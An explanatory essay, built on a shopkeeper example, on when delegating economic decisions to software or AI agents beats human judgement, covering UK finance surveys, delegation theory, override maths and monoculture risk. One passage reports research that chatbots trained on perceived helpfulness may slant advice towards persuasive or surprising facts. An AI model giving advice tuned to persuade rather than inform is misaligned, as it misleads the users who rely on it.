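# Do AI Systems Make Better Economic Decisions Than People?

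## What delegating an economic decision means, and how much is delegated now

Economic decisions are choices about money, goods or labour with uncertain results, such as what price to charge, how much stock to order, whom to lend to or which shares to sell. Firms, investors and consumers now leave a growing number of these choices to software. The software ranges from a one-line reordering rule in a shop's till to agents that run on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and can read a supplier's email and send back an order. Economists, computer scientists and regulators are studying whether delegating these choices makes them better or worse, using theory, experiments, simulated markets, company records and, lately, trials with real money. The answer depends heavily on the kind of software, how much authority it has and who is judging.

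Every evening, a shopkeeper decides how many cartons of milk to buy for the next day. Her decision involves a forecast (how many cartons customers will want), a goal (say, profit), a choice (50 cartons) and an act (sending the order and paying for it). If a program only makes the forecast, she still makes the decision. Delegation begins when she gives a system the authority to make the choice and carry it out without a person approving each order. She overrides the system if she changes its order from 50 cartons to 30, and she is a "human in the loop" if no order goes to the supplier until she approves it.

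The boundary is less clear in practice. A shopkeeper who has pressed "approve" every evening for a year without looking has in effect delegated the decision. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes a similar process in finance, where authority passes from people to systems through inertia while the firm remains legally responsible.

### Degrees of autonomy and kinds of system

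*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses a four-level scale of autonomy, which DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) sets out. The scale fits a shop as well as a bank. At the lowest level, advice, the system suggests ordering 50 cartons and the shopkeeper decides what to order. At the next, action within fixed limits, the system places orders itself, but only for products on a list and only up to, say, £200 a day. Under conditional autonomy, it has a wider remit but needs approval for certain actions, such as a first order from a new supplier. Under broad autonomy, it chooses the products and suppliers and spends from the shop's account, and the shopkeeper checks the books once a month.

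This ordering is rough, because a system that may spend £10,000 a day on listed goods without asking anyone can do more damage than one that has to ask about every new supplier. Other scales describe the person's job instead of the software's permissions. The FCA uses one that comes from a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* by the law firm Burges Salmon. That scale runs from "operators", who use AI for defined tasks, to "observers", who monitor the outcomes of systems that act continuously.

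A system's authority and its sophistication are separate matters. The oldest systems follow fixed rules, such as ordering enough cartons to get back to 60 when fewer than 20 remain. Anyone can read the numbers a person has set, but the rule keeps restocking to 60 even after the school across the road closes and demand falls. A statistical predictor estimates tomorrow's sales from past sales, the weekday and the weather, and a formula turns the estimate into an order. This system adapts, but only to patterns in its data.

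A reinforcement learner works by trial and error. In Q-learning, the version that economists simulate most often, the program keeps a table with an estimate of long-run profit for every pair of situation and order size. After each day it adjusts one entry:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (today's profit + γ × best estimate for tomorrow's situation − old estimate)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one day's result moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later profit counts relative to profit today. The program learns which orders are sensible only by trying them, including bad ones, which lose money if the shop is real.

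An LLM agent is a large language model with tools, memory and a goal, so that it can act over many steps. The shopkeeper writes an instruction in plain English, and the agent checks the stock, compares price lists and writes to suppliers. Advisor Perspectives (2026) contrasts rules that people write and can interpret with the agent's behaviour, which comes from billions of parameters fitted to training data. Developers have already put these agents in charge of small real shops. A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends prices from data, and it can belong to any of these kinds.

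A firm may let a crude rule reorder inventory for ten years without human review, while its most capable LLM only drafts memos. The number of advanced AI systems a firm uses is therefore a poor measure of how many decisions it has delegated.

### Three yardsticks

Decision quality is how well a choice serves the stated goal, and researchers measure it by profit, loss, loan defaults, forecast error or welfare. One day's result is a poor guide to it. Suppose a carton costs the shop 40p and sells for £1, leftovers are worthless, and tomorrow is equally likely to bring 42 buyers or 60. Ordering 42 earns £25.20 either way. Ordering 60 earns £36 on a busy day and £18 on a slow one, an average of £27, so it is the better order. But on a slow day it leaves 18 cartons unsold, and would look like a mistake to anyone who saw only that day. A fair test compares many decisions with what a person would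 have chosen given the same information.

Course correction means noticing that a series of decisions is failing and changing it. If roadworks halve a shop's trade, the shopkeeper sees the empty street on Monday morning. A predictor that averages the last eight weeks of sales lowers its forecast by only about 6% after the first bad week and takes all eight weeks to reflect the full drop. People can be slow too: a shopkeeper who is sure that trade will return soon may over-order for just as long. Poor supervision can also delay correction. The CFA Institute recounts that the hedge fund Two Sigma agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million to settle charges from the US securities regulator, after a researcher had altered live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. A person introduced that fault and automated models kept acting on it, so it is hard to attribute to either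 alone.

Volatility is the size of the swings in a price or other outcome over a given time. One shop's milk order hardly affects it. But if every shop in a town rents the same forecasting model, an arrangement economists call a monoculture, their orders can move prices together. When the model predicts a heatwave, all the shops order ice cream on the same night, and the wholesaler's price jumps. If the forecast is wrong, they have made correlated errors, which are mistakes at the same time and in the same direction, and every shop has too much ice cream, though each order may have looked sensible by itself. Prices ought to move when there is news, so the concern is volatility beyond what the news warrants.

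### Why "better" needs an owner

A pricing system that learns to charge more for the last cartons on a snowy evening does better than the shopkeeper if the goal is profit, but her customers would not call it an improvement. If the systems in rival shops all keep prices high without any agreement between the owners (tacit collusion), the owners gain at their customers' expense.

Bank deposits are a less obvious case. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), reported a warning from Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. American current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer with $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10, so an agent that moves the money is plainly serving the customer. Sløk's concern is that banks use those cheap deposits to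 fund their loans and could lose a great many of them at once. Charlie Scharf, who runs the bank Wells Fargo, called the worry completely exaggerated because better rates have been available for years and anyone can switch online. That is true, but it also supports Sløk's concern. If people leave money at 0.1% when a few minutes' work would earn them over thirty times as much, banks' cheap funding depends on customers not bothering to switch, and an agent would switch for them.

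The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, said in the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that firms may have sound private reasons to deploy agents in payments or markets and still ignore the costs to others. These costs, which economists call externalities, could include more payments fraud or markets more prone to sharp moves. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, had earlier said that a generative AI model's objectives may not be fully clear, let alone in line with society's, as The Stack reported in *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. A study that finds higher profits for a firm doesn't show whether customers or the market also benefited, which needs separate evidence.

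### The case for and the case against

The argument for delegation starts with people's limited attention. Nobody at a shop with 3,000 products can think hard about each one every evening, so without software, staff would often just glance at the shelf. Software applies the same method at any hour, and fixing a fault in it corrects every later decision. A commentator in Fast Company Middle East credits agents with enormous advantages in speed, precision and round-the-clock monitoring. Requiring human approval for every action would greatly reduce these advantages. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Breeden told a central bankers' forum in June 2026 that a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. If so, the practical choice is which limits to set for agents.

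But agents' mistakes spread just as quickly. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, named the speed at which agents can act as the main source of new risk. Agents that respond to similar information can also push a market in the same direction, and Goldstein (2026), writing for a European Central Bank forum, discusses thinner liquidity, excess volatility and fragile prices as possible results. Members of the Bank of England's policy committee have raised similar concerns about trading agents. The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) also refers to recent incidents in which developers struggled to control single agents and groups of agents. Most of these claims about market-wide risk are still forecasts, because so few firms have let agents trade.

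### How much firms delegate now

The most detailed count comes from the Bank of England and FCA survey, published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT reports that 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. Eighty per cent used agents to support human decisions, 46% let agents act within predefined rules, 22% granted conditional autonomy and 2% granted broad autonomy. These shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can run agents with different degrees of autonomy.

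Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. Even if the respondents were a random sample of the industry, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%. They were probably not typical. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a separate survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI at all, compared with around 75% in the Bank and FCA's 2024 survey, and larger firms adopted it at over twice the rate of smaller ones. The 2026 figures are also self-reported, and they count firms, so a company with one agent counts as much as a bank with thousands. The regulators themselves present the results as evidence about the participating firms.

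The firms were cautious about delegating consequential actions. No more than 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or expected to within a year. Automated messages to customers were more common, at 16%, or 34% including planned deployments.

Dependence on vendors has grown faster than autonomy. Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Three providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, while 81% relied mainly on the vendors' own assurances. Firms could therefore make correlated errors even with hardly any broad autonomy, since one faulty update could lead many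 of them to miscalculate their risks at once. Their ability to correct course also looks weak, since only about half of the full-survey firms reported ongoing monitoring, although 94% had company-wide AI policies or standards.

In trading, people still make the decisions. According to 凤凰网, the Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. The restriction applies to AI that chooses what to trade, not to the conventional programs that have routinely split up and executed orders by fixed rules for decades. A week later, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found traders citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships as reasons that agentic traders are far off, though traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion. Almazora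 (2026), in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*, describes large American banks assigning agents work in trading, treasury and wealth management. The accounts are compatible, since an agent can do a lot of work on a trading desk without choosing the trades. At the hedge fund Man Group, for instance, a system called AlphaGPT drafts the rationale for trades and flags oddities in data before they reach the live signals, according to Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*.

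The firms' reason, according to the March record of the Bank of England's committee, was that advanced AI was too hard to interpret and predict, and that its potential risks in important uses exceeded its potential gains. The committee expected the firms' view to change, possibly quickly, as the technology improved.

Banks are also restricting the outside agents their customers use. The broker Charles Schwab, which holds $13.3 trillion of client assets, blocks unauthorised agents from logging in as clients, Cailian Press reported. It plans a controlled channel that will let outside models read balances and research but not transfer money. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America have also set limits. Liability is part of the reason, because no US federal law comprehensively settles who pays when an agent loses a customer's money. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, says customers who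 authorise an outside agent are responsible for that choice. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants developers to be held responsible for their products.

Other surveys report far higher figures, mostly because they use looser definitions. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. In a breakdown that appears to come from the same survey, the software vendor Cognetryx reports that 7% keep a person in every decision, 55% allow limited autonomy under active human oversight, 33% let agents act alone within guardrails and 5% grant high autonomy. The last three groups add up to 93%, so most of the firms counted as giving agents autonomy still have people actively supervising them. The 5% is therefore the figure to compare with Britain's 2%.

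Outside finance, comparable figures are very hard to find. The UK government cites an early-2025 survey which found that 16% of firms across the whole economy used AI. That figure is nearly two years old and covers any use of AI, whether or not firms delegate decisions to it. It also misses older automation. A shop whose till has reordered milk by a fixed rule since the 1990s would probably say it does not use AI.

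## Theory: when one delegated decision beats a human one

Economists developed a theory of delegation long before AI systems could make economic decisions, mostly with bosses and subordinates in mind. In this theory, a principal hands over a decision and an agent makes it. The principal benefits because the agent knows things she doesn't, or can find them out more easily, but she also risks the agent using his authority for his own ends. For example, a shop assistant may know better than the owner which cheeses sell, but order the ones that are easy to stack.

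### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about the options does best to approve whatever her subordinate proposes, since her own guess could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she still holds the formal authority. Bosses with too many decisions to make, or too little time for each, often end up in this position.

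Their model also puts a value on having the final say. Suppose a shopkeeper must choose one of several new suppliers, and the best one for her would bring in B = £100. She finds out which one that is with probability E, and her assistant learns about the suppliers with probability e. If he picks his own favourite, she earns αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she can expect to earn:

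if she keeps the final say: EB + (1 − E)eαB

if she gives it to him: eαB + (1 − e)EB

Keeping the final say raises her expected payoff by Ee(1 − α)B, so it matters only when both of them know the options and favour different ones. With E = 30%, e = 90% and α = 0.8, she expects £80.40 if she keeps the final say and £75 if she gives it up.

This difference is never negative, so giving up the final say must have some other benefit to be worthwhile. In the model, the benefit is that the assistant makes more effort, because he has less reason to study the suppliers if his boss may overrule him. Suppose he would learn about them 60% of the time when she can overrule him and 90% when she can't. Keeping the final say now brings her £63.60, and giving it up still brings her £75.

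Overruling a program doesn't change its effort, so this reason disappears when the agent is software. The main remaining consideration is the value of the principal's time. If the shopkeeper doesn't look into the suppliers and accepts the choice of a program with the same e and α as the diligent assistant, she expects £72. Looking into them herself would give her a 30% chance of knowing better, which adds £8.40. If that takes an hour she values at £15, she should accept the program's choice.

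The model favors the principal by assuming that she overrules the agent only when she knows for certain which option is best. Real people also overrule on hunches, and if they do this badly, they can end up worse off than if they had no final say.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI. It points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers approve every decision. If a program shows the shopkeeper only three of forty suppliers, she is choosing among just those three.

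### Differing aims without self-interest

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies two ways in which an artificial agent can diverge from its principal even if it has no interests of its own. The principal cannot write down her objective completely, and the agent acts on information she never sees, such as a vendor's web page that she would have distrusted. Paying the agent more won't help with either problem, which leaves monitoring what it does and building in constraints on what it can do.

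Training can introduce a further divergence. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) notes that developers typically judge a chatbot's advice on how helpful it seems during the conversation rather than on how the user's decision turns out. This can reward advice for being convincing or novel. The paper constructs an example where a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that states only true facts, because it dwells on the surprising ones. The example shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

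Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers a principal who can either ask a better-informed agent for advice or let him decide. He finds that she should let him decide as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large compared with her own uncertainty. An agent with slightly different aims slants his advice, and she discounts it because she expects this, so useful information is lost. That loss usually hurts her more than his slightly biased decision would. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

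This argument applies poorly to a simple sales-forecasting model, which does not inflate its forecast to get a larger order approved. A shopkeeper can therefore use the forecast as advice without losing information to deliberate distortion. The argument applies better to an LLM whose training rewarded it for persuading people, but even then it doesn't support full delegation, because whatever skewed the LLM's advice may also skew its decision.

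### Limits instead of approval

A manager can usually delegate part of a decision. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) studies a manager who can let a better-informed worker choose among three projects, or can first rule some out. In most situations the two want the same project, but in one they want opposite things. If the chance of agreement is above 70%, the manager does best to leave all three projects open. Below about 52%, she should leave the worker no choice. In between, she should rule out only the project that would hurt her most in a conflict. When the chance of agreement is 60%, for example, she expects 60 points from full delegation, 64 from no delegation and 70 from ruling out that one project.

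The exact thresholds depend on the payoffs, but the reasoning suits software because a limit is easy to code and doesn't cause the resentment a worker might feel. A shopkeeper who caps the program's daily order at £200 keeps most of the benefit of its forecasts and avoids the most expensive mistakes. In the laboratory, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found that managers set tighter limits as their interests diverged from the workers', although many preferred to make the decision themselves after hearing the worker's advice.

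Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the action later at some cost. She reverses it only when the loss from letting it stand exceeds the cost of reversal. This works for a milk order she can cancel until midnight, but not for an irreversible payment.

### Bias, noise and the record of statistical rules

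So far the agent has simply been "informed" or not. To compare a person's judgement with a program's, it helps to split error into two parts. Bias is the average error over many similar cases. Noise is the scatter around that average, the part that makes the same person judge the same case differently on different days. If noise is measured as a standard deviation, then:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

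Suppose the right order on a certain kind of Tuesday is 50 cartons of milk. The shopkeeper orders 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, depending on her mood and on whether the last customer complained about an empty shelf. Her average squared error is 52, of which 16 comes from bias and 36 from noise. Automating her judgement with a formula that always orders 54 removes the noise but keeps the bias, so the squared error falls to 16 even though the formula contains no knowledge she lacks.

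The formula doesn't have to match her average to beat her. Its bias only has to be below about 7 cartons, the square root of 52. With a bias of 8 cartons it does worse than she does, every such Tuesday. If 100 branches had managers with judgement like hers, and each manager's noise were independent of the others', much of the noise in their total order would cancel out, but the bias would not.

A formula fitted to what customers bought, instead of what she ordered, can also reduce the bias, but only if the records measure demand. Tills record sales, which understate demand on days when the milk ran out, so a formula trained on those records without correction will order too little.

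Some software is noisy too. A Q-learning program tries some orders at random while it learns, and an LLM agent can give different answers to the same question. Only fixed rules and fitted formulas that nobody is retraining are guaranteed to be perfectly consistent.

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical rules since the 1950s. In Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, simple rules generally did as well as or better than experts who weighed the evidence in their heads. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic)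 and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* covered 136 comparisons over a wide range of outcomes and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always as good or better.

A 10% advantage is modest, but it came from rules far cruder than current software, and the direction of the result held across very different subjects. The evidence is weaker for business decisions because these studies tested predictions, and a good forecast of demand can still lead to a bad order if the program has the wrong goal. The mechanical method replaces the person who combines the evidence, but it often still depends on people to supply that evidence, such as an interviewer's ratings.

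*The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) reviews more recent studies that find machine learning more accurate than experts at medical diagnosis, at predicting misconduct by defendants awaiting trial and at predicting workers' productivity. Showing experts the algorithm's prediction sometimes makes them less accurate, partly because they don't know how much their own information overlaps with the algorithm's.

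### Decisions that nobody took before

So far we have compared a program's choice with a person's, but often the alternative to the program is that nobody chooses. Suppose that reconsidering the price of one of the shop's 3,000 products takes an employee two minutes, which costs 50p at £15 an hour, and raises that day's profit by 10p on average. Doing this for every product would lose £1,200 a day, so the prices stay where they are. A program that makes half the improvement, 5p, at a cost of 1p per product would add £120 a day to the shop's profit, even though its decisions are worse than the employee's would be.

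In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) develop this argument from Ronald Coase's work on transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as finding prices, negotiating and checking that the other side has delivered. Much of this is human labour that agents may be able to do very cheaply. They expect people to use agents for decisions they would otherwise make badly, but also for decisions that an agent makes no better, or even worse, with a small fraction of the effort. They think tasks that nobody would otherwise have attempted may matter more. An agent can ask forty plumbers for quotes where a homeowner would have called two, and it can watch for a better price for months.

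This argument applies less well when everyone delegates than when one user does. Shahidi and colleagues note that when applying for jobs became easy, employers began receiving several times as many applications, which someone has to sort through.

For a single user, though, the argument is strong, and it affects how to test agents fairly. An experiment that compares an agent with an attentive person on the same ten decisions leaves out the 2,990 that the person would never have reached. The argument also assumes that mistakes are small. A thousand price changes that each gain 4p are worth £40, but a single error that sells a £60 bottle of whisky for £6 wipes out that gain.

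### Knowledge that never reaches the data

The best-known argument for leaving decisions with people on the spot comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which attacked central planning. As Acemoglu (2023) summarises it, Hayek argued that no central authority could adequately collect and process the scattered, incomplete information that individuals have about their own preferences and circumstances. For example, a shopkeeper knows that the school trip is on Thursday and that the regular who buys eight cartons for his café has gone on holiday, but the till records neither fact.

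Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can turn local, unspoken knowledge into data that others can use, and it lets whoever is in charge process much more data. A head office could then make choices that it used to leave to branch managers. Goldfarb, replying in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that such centralisation is a possibility worth taking seriously.

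The shopkeeper can tell an LLM agent about a school trip in one sentence, whereas an old forecasting formula has no input for it. But she has to know the trip matters, remember to mention it and find that worth her time. Much of her local knowledge comes to mind only when she sees a strange order and wonders why it looks wrong.

How much is such knowledge worth against a machine's larger supply of data? Iakovlev and Liang compare two evaluators of, say, a patient or a loan applicant. The algorithm sees a long list of facts, the same list for everyone. The human sees fewer facts but can pick up the ones that matter for this particular person. The authors even give the human the best possible conversation, in which the most useful facts always come up. They still find that, as the number of possible facts grows, the expected benefit of tailoring shrinks towards zero. If the human sees 10% of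 the facts and the algorithm 90%, then under mild conditions the algorithm is the better choice for anyone who wants an accurate assessment once there are as few as 14 facts. (Someone who does better when the evaluator knows less about them should prefer the human.)

The result depends on nobody knowing in advance which of the unusual facts matter or how. It can fail when only a few facts are relevant, or when people already understand what a particular fact implies. The surgeon Atul Gawande, whom Iakovlev and Liang quote, gives the standard example. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema next week, but anyone who knows that the person is laid up with a broken leg will predict better. Local knowledge is most valuable when it is a specific fact with an obvious consequence. A general feeling of knowing one's customers is not that kind of knowledge, and people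 may overrate themselves most when they rely on it.

Broken legs are rare for each person, but events that the data don't cover can still decide which method is better over a year. Suppose a program earns a shop £2 a day more than the shopkeeper would on ordinary days, but loses £60 more than she would on days unlike any in its records, such as the first day of a road closure. The program stays ahead if such days make up less than 2/62 of the year, or about 12 days. With 15 of them, it beats her on 350 days and still ends the year £200 behind. A test run over a month without such days would miss this. People don't reliably handle new situations well either, so the £60 difference needs to be measured rather than assumed.

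### Instructions that leave things out

An agent with all the relevant facts can still choose badly because the instruction omits part of what the principal wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent follows the instruction exactly and buys a non-refundable ticket for a flight with an extremely long layover.

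Suppose the cheapest ticket costs $1,020 and the next one $1,100, but the cheapest involves 22 more hours of waiting. If the traveller would pay $15 to avoid an hour in an airport, the cheapest ticket saves her $80 but adds $330 worth of waiting, so she is $250 worse off. She wanted the lowest value of price + 15 × hours, but she wrote down only the price. A human travel agent would probably have guessed that she cared about waiting too. A capable LLM agent may also infer this, but it can't determine whether this traveller values an hour at $15 or at $2.

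Ellis and Huang tested whether people convey such preferences better through written instructions or through their past choices. They had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received only a person's past choices, and another received only the written instructions. Each then predicted the person's choices in 13 new pairs. The agent with the past choices was right 74% of the time, and the one with the instructions was right 71% of the time. Two past choices were enough to predict as accurately as the written instructions did.

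A gain of three percentage points is less than half a choice in 13, so giving the agent past choices helps only slightly. Not every mismatch is the agent's mistake, because people may choose differently when they face nearly the same lottery twice. But an agent with instructions written by an AI did about as well as the one with the past choices, so good instructions were possible and people had trouble writing them. When participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they also picked the more accurate one no more often than chance.

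Better models may not remove this difficulty entirely. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to get better at understanding what their principals write, but principals may still fail to express what they want. This second problem should be worst for choices with many aspects. Someone selling a house mainly has to explain how she would trade price against speed, whereas a buyer may not realise that she keeps choosing houses with large windows until someone points it out.

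### When an override pays

A manager who delegates decisions to software but keeps the power to override it can, in theory, combine its consistency with her own local knowledge. Whether she gains from this depends on how often her overrides are right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 choices and she overrides 100 of them. Each right override gains the firm $10 and each wrong one loses it $10. If half of her overrides are right, the gains and losses cancel. If 40% are right, the firm gains $400 and loses $600, a net loss of $200, even though 40 of her overrides improved on the software's choices.

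More generally, let G be the gain from a right override, L the loss from a wrong one and p the share that are right. Overriding breaks even when pG = (1 − p)L, which gives:

break-even share = L / (G + L)

If a right override gains $30 and a wrong one loses $10, the manager breaks even when 25% of her overrides are right. If a right override gains $10 and a wrong one loses $40, she needs to be right 80% of the time. The cost of her time also raises the break-even share. In the original example, if she reviews all 1,000 choices to find the 100 she changes, and each review costs 20 cents, the reviews cost $200 and the break-even share rises from 50% to 60%.

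The better the software, the harder it is for a manager to be right in half of her overrides. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a manager who overrides at random will be right at most 10% of the time, and her 100 overrides will lose at least $800. To reach 50%, she must act on signs that are nine times as likely to appear when the software is wrong as when it is right. If they are only twice as likely, about 18% of her overrides will be right. If the software is wrong in just 2% of 1,000 cases, it makes only 20 mistakes, so a manager who overrides 100 times loses money even if she catches them all.

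People can therefore expect to exceed the break-even share when they know a specific fact that the software lacks and that clearly changes the answer. A manager who has just heard that the road outside will close tomorrow can be nearly certain that an order based on last month's sales is too large. A manager who thinks an order "looks a bit high" is usually reacting to the same sales history the software has already used, and adding noise. Experiments inside firms have measured which of these two cases better describes real overrides.

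The other favourable case is when the stakes are lopsided. If the traveller's agent has to ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket, refusing a bad itinerary saves her $250, and refusing a good one might cost her $10 because the fare has risen by the time she changes her mind. She breaks even if about 4% of her refusals are right.

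## Theory: speed of correction, feedback and shared errors

Because software acts so fast, it can end a mistake sooner than a person would, or repeat it many more times before anyone notices.

Suppose a shopkeeper misreads a supplier's price list. She reprices 30 products a day, and each wrong price costs the shop 20p a day. After five days she notices and starts correcting 30 prices each morning. The mistake costs a total of £150. If a program misreads the same list, it reprices all 3,000 products overnight and the shop loses £600 a day, although the program can restore every price at once when someone finds the fault. If the shop is open ten hours a day, the program's mistake costs less than hers only if someone finds it within two and a half hours of opening.

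### Fast corrections based on old information

Many economic decisions are attempts to close a gap, such as a price that is too high or stock that is too low. Suppose a shop has been 100 litres of milk short of its target for two days. Each evening, a program orders enough to replace the day's sales plus 80% of the shortfall. If its stock count is up to date, the shortfall drops to 20 litres and then to 4. If the count is a day old, the program orders an extra 80 litres on the first evening and another 80 on the second, when only 20 are missing. The shop then has 60 litres too many, and a few days later it is short again. A program that corrects only 20% of the shortfall each evening does much better with the same day-old count.

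| Day | 80% correction, fresh count | 80% correction, day-old count | 20% correction, day-old count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 4 | −60 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −76 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.16 | −28 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 32.8 | 23.2 |

(Negative numbers are surpluses.) If the program corrects a share k of the gap and its information is one period old, the rule is:

next gap = current gap − k × previous gap

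The gap shrinks smoothly if k is 25% or less, and overshoots zero if k is higher. At 100% it swings between 100 and −100 forever, and above 100% the swings grow. Corrections have to be smaller when the information is older. If it is two periods old, overshooting begins at about 15% and growing swings at about 62%.

Faster correction therefore helps only when new feedback arrives between corrections. Suppose a program changes the price of a bottle of wine every hour but receives sales figures only at closing time. It estimates from last night's figures that the price is £1 too high, so it cuts the price by only 20p. It repeats this cut every hour for ten hours, and by closing time the bottle is £1 too cheap. The next day it makes the opposite mistake. A single 20p cut each day would have moved the price steadily towards the right level.

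A better program keeps track of the corrections it has already made. If the milk program subtracts the 80 litres it has just ordered, it finds that only 20 are missing, and the shortfall shrinks from 100 litres to 20 and then to 4, even with the old count. This works as long as each correction has the expected effect, which is a safer assumption for a milk order than for a price cut.

Other firms' programs may also be responding to the same gap. If five shops each order 20% of a town-wide shortage, together they order 100% of it. With day-old figures, the town then swings between shortage and glut without settling, even though each program would have worked well alone. Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast, exist partly to give traders time to work out what is happening.

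### Errors that fail to cancel out

How far the errors of separate firms cancel out depends on how similar those errors are. Let n be the number of firms, s the typical size of each firm's error and r the correlation between any two firms' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means everyone makes the same one. If nobody is biased on average:

variance of the average error = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

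The square root of this is the typical size of the average error. Suppose 100 shops each typically misjudge their milk order by 10 cartons. If their errors are unrelated, the average error is typically only 1 carton, because the shops that order too much offset those that order too little. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, the average error is typically about 7.1 cartons. Adding more shops barely helps, since it can't fall below 7.07. The average of the 100 shops is then about as accurate as the average of two shops with unrelated errors.

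A single shop is affected mostly by its own error. The average error across shops matters to the wholesaler, whose prices depend on the total order. It also matters to customers, because when their shop runs out, they can go to another only if it still has stock.

Software can make individual decisions more accurate and still make their average less accurate. Suppose the 100 shops replace managers whose errors are unrelated with a program that halves the typical error to 5 cartons, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between shops. The error in the average across shops rises from 1 carton to about 3.6. A correlation of just 0.03 would cancel the benefit of the program's greater accuracy.

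But human investors and managers herd too. Investors were following each other into bubbles long before there were computers, and managers read the same trade press and copy the same competitors. If the managers' errors had a correlation of 0.3, their average error would be about 5.5 cartons, which is worse than a program that made the same 5-carton error in every shop. So comparing software with perfectly independent people exaggerates the harm from monoculture. However, people usually need some time to copy each other, while identical programs can all act in the same second.

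### When a more accurate shared model makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even when there is no shock and the shared model is more accurate than the people it replaces. Most warnings about monoculture concern a shock that the shared model handles badly.

Their example is hiring. Suppose two shops each want one assistant, and the many applicants include one who is outstanding. Each shop's manager ranks her first half the time, independently of the other. A program that both shops can rent ranks her first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. The shops hire in random order, each taking the highest applicant on its list who is still available. (I ignore the small chance that two different rankings favour the same wrong person.)

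If both shops rely on their managers, one of them hires her 75% of the time, so each has a 37.5% chance. A shop that switches to the program raises its own chance to 45% and lowers its rival's to 35%. The rival can then raise its chance to 36% by switching too. When both shops use the program, one of them hires her only 72% of the time. Both are worse off than when they relied on their managers, but neither would gain by switching back alone, because its chance would fall to 35%.

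This is because the shop that hires second takes the next name on the shared program's list, without a new assessment of the applicants. A manager's independent ranking gives the shops another chance to find someone the program missed. They would hire her most often, 80% of the time, if one shop used the program and the other relied on its manager.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers two firms and assumes that the firm hiring second benefits from having an independent ranking, and does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though the combined quality of their hires will be lower. This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

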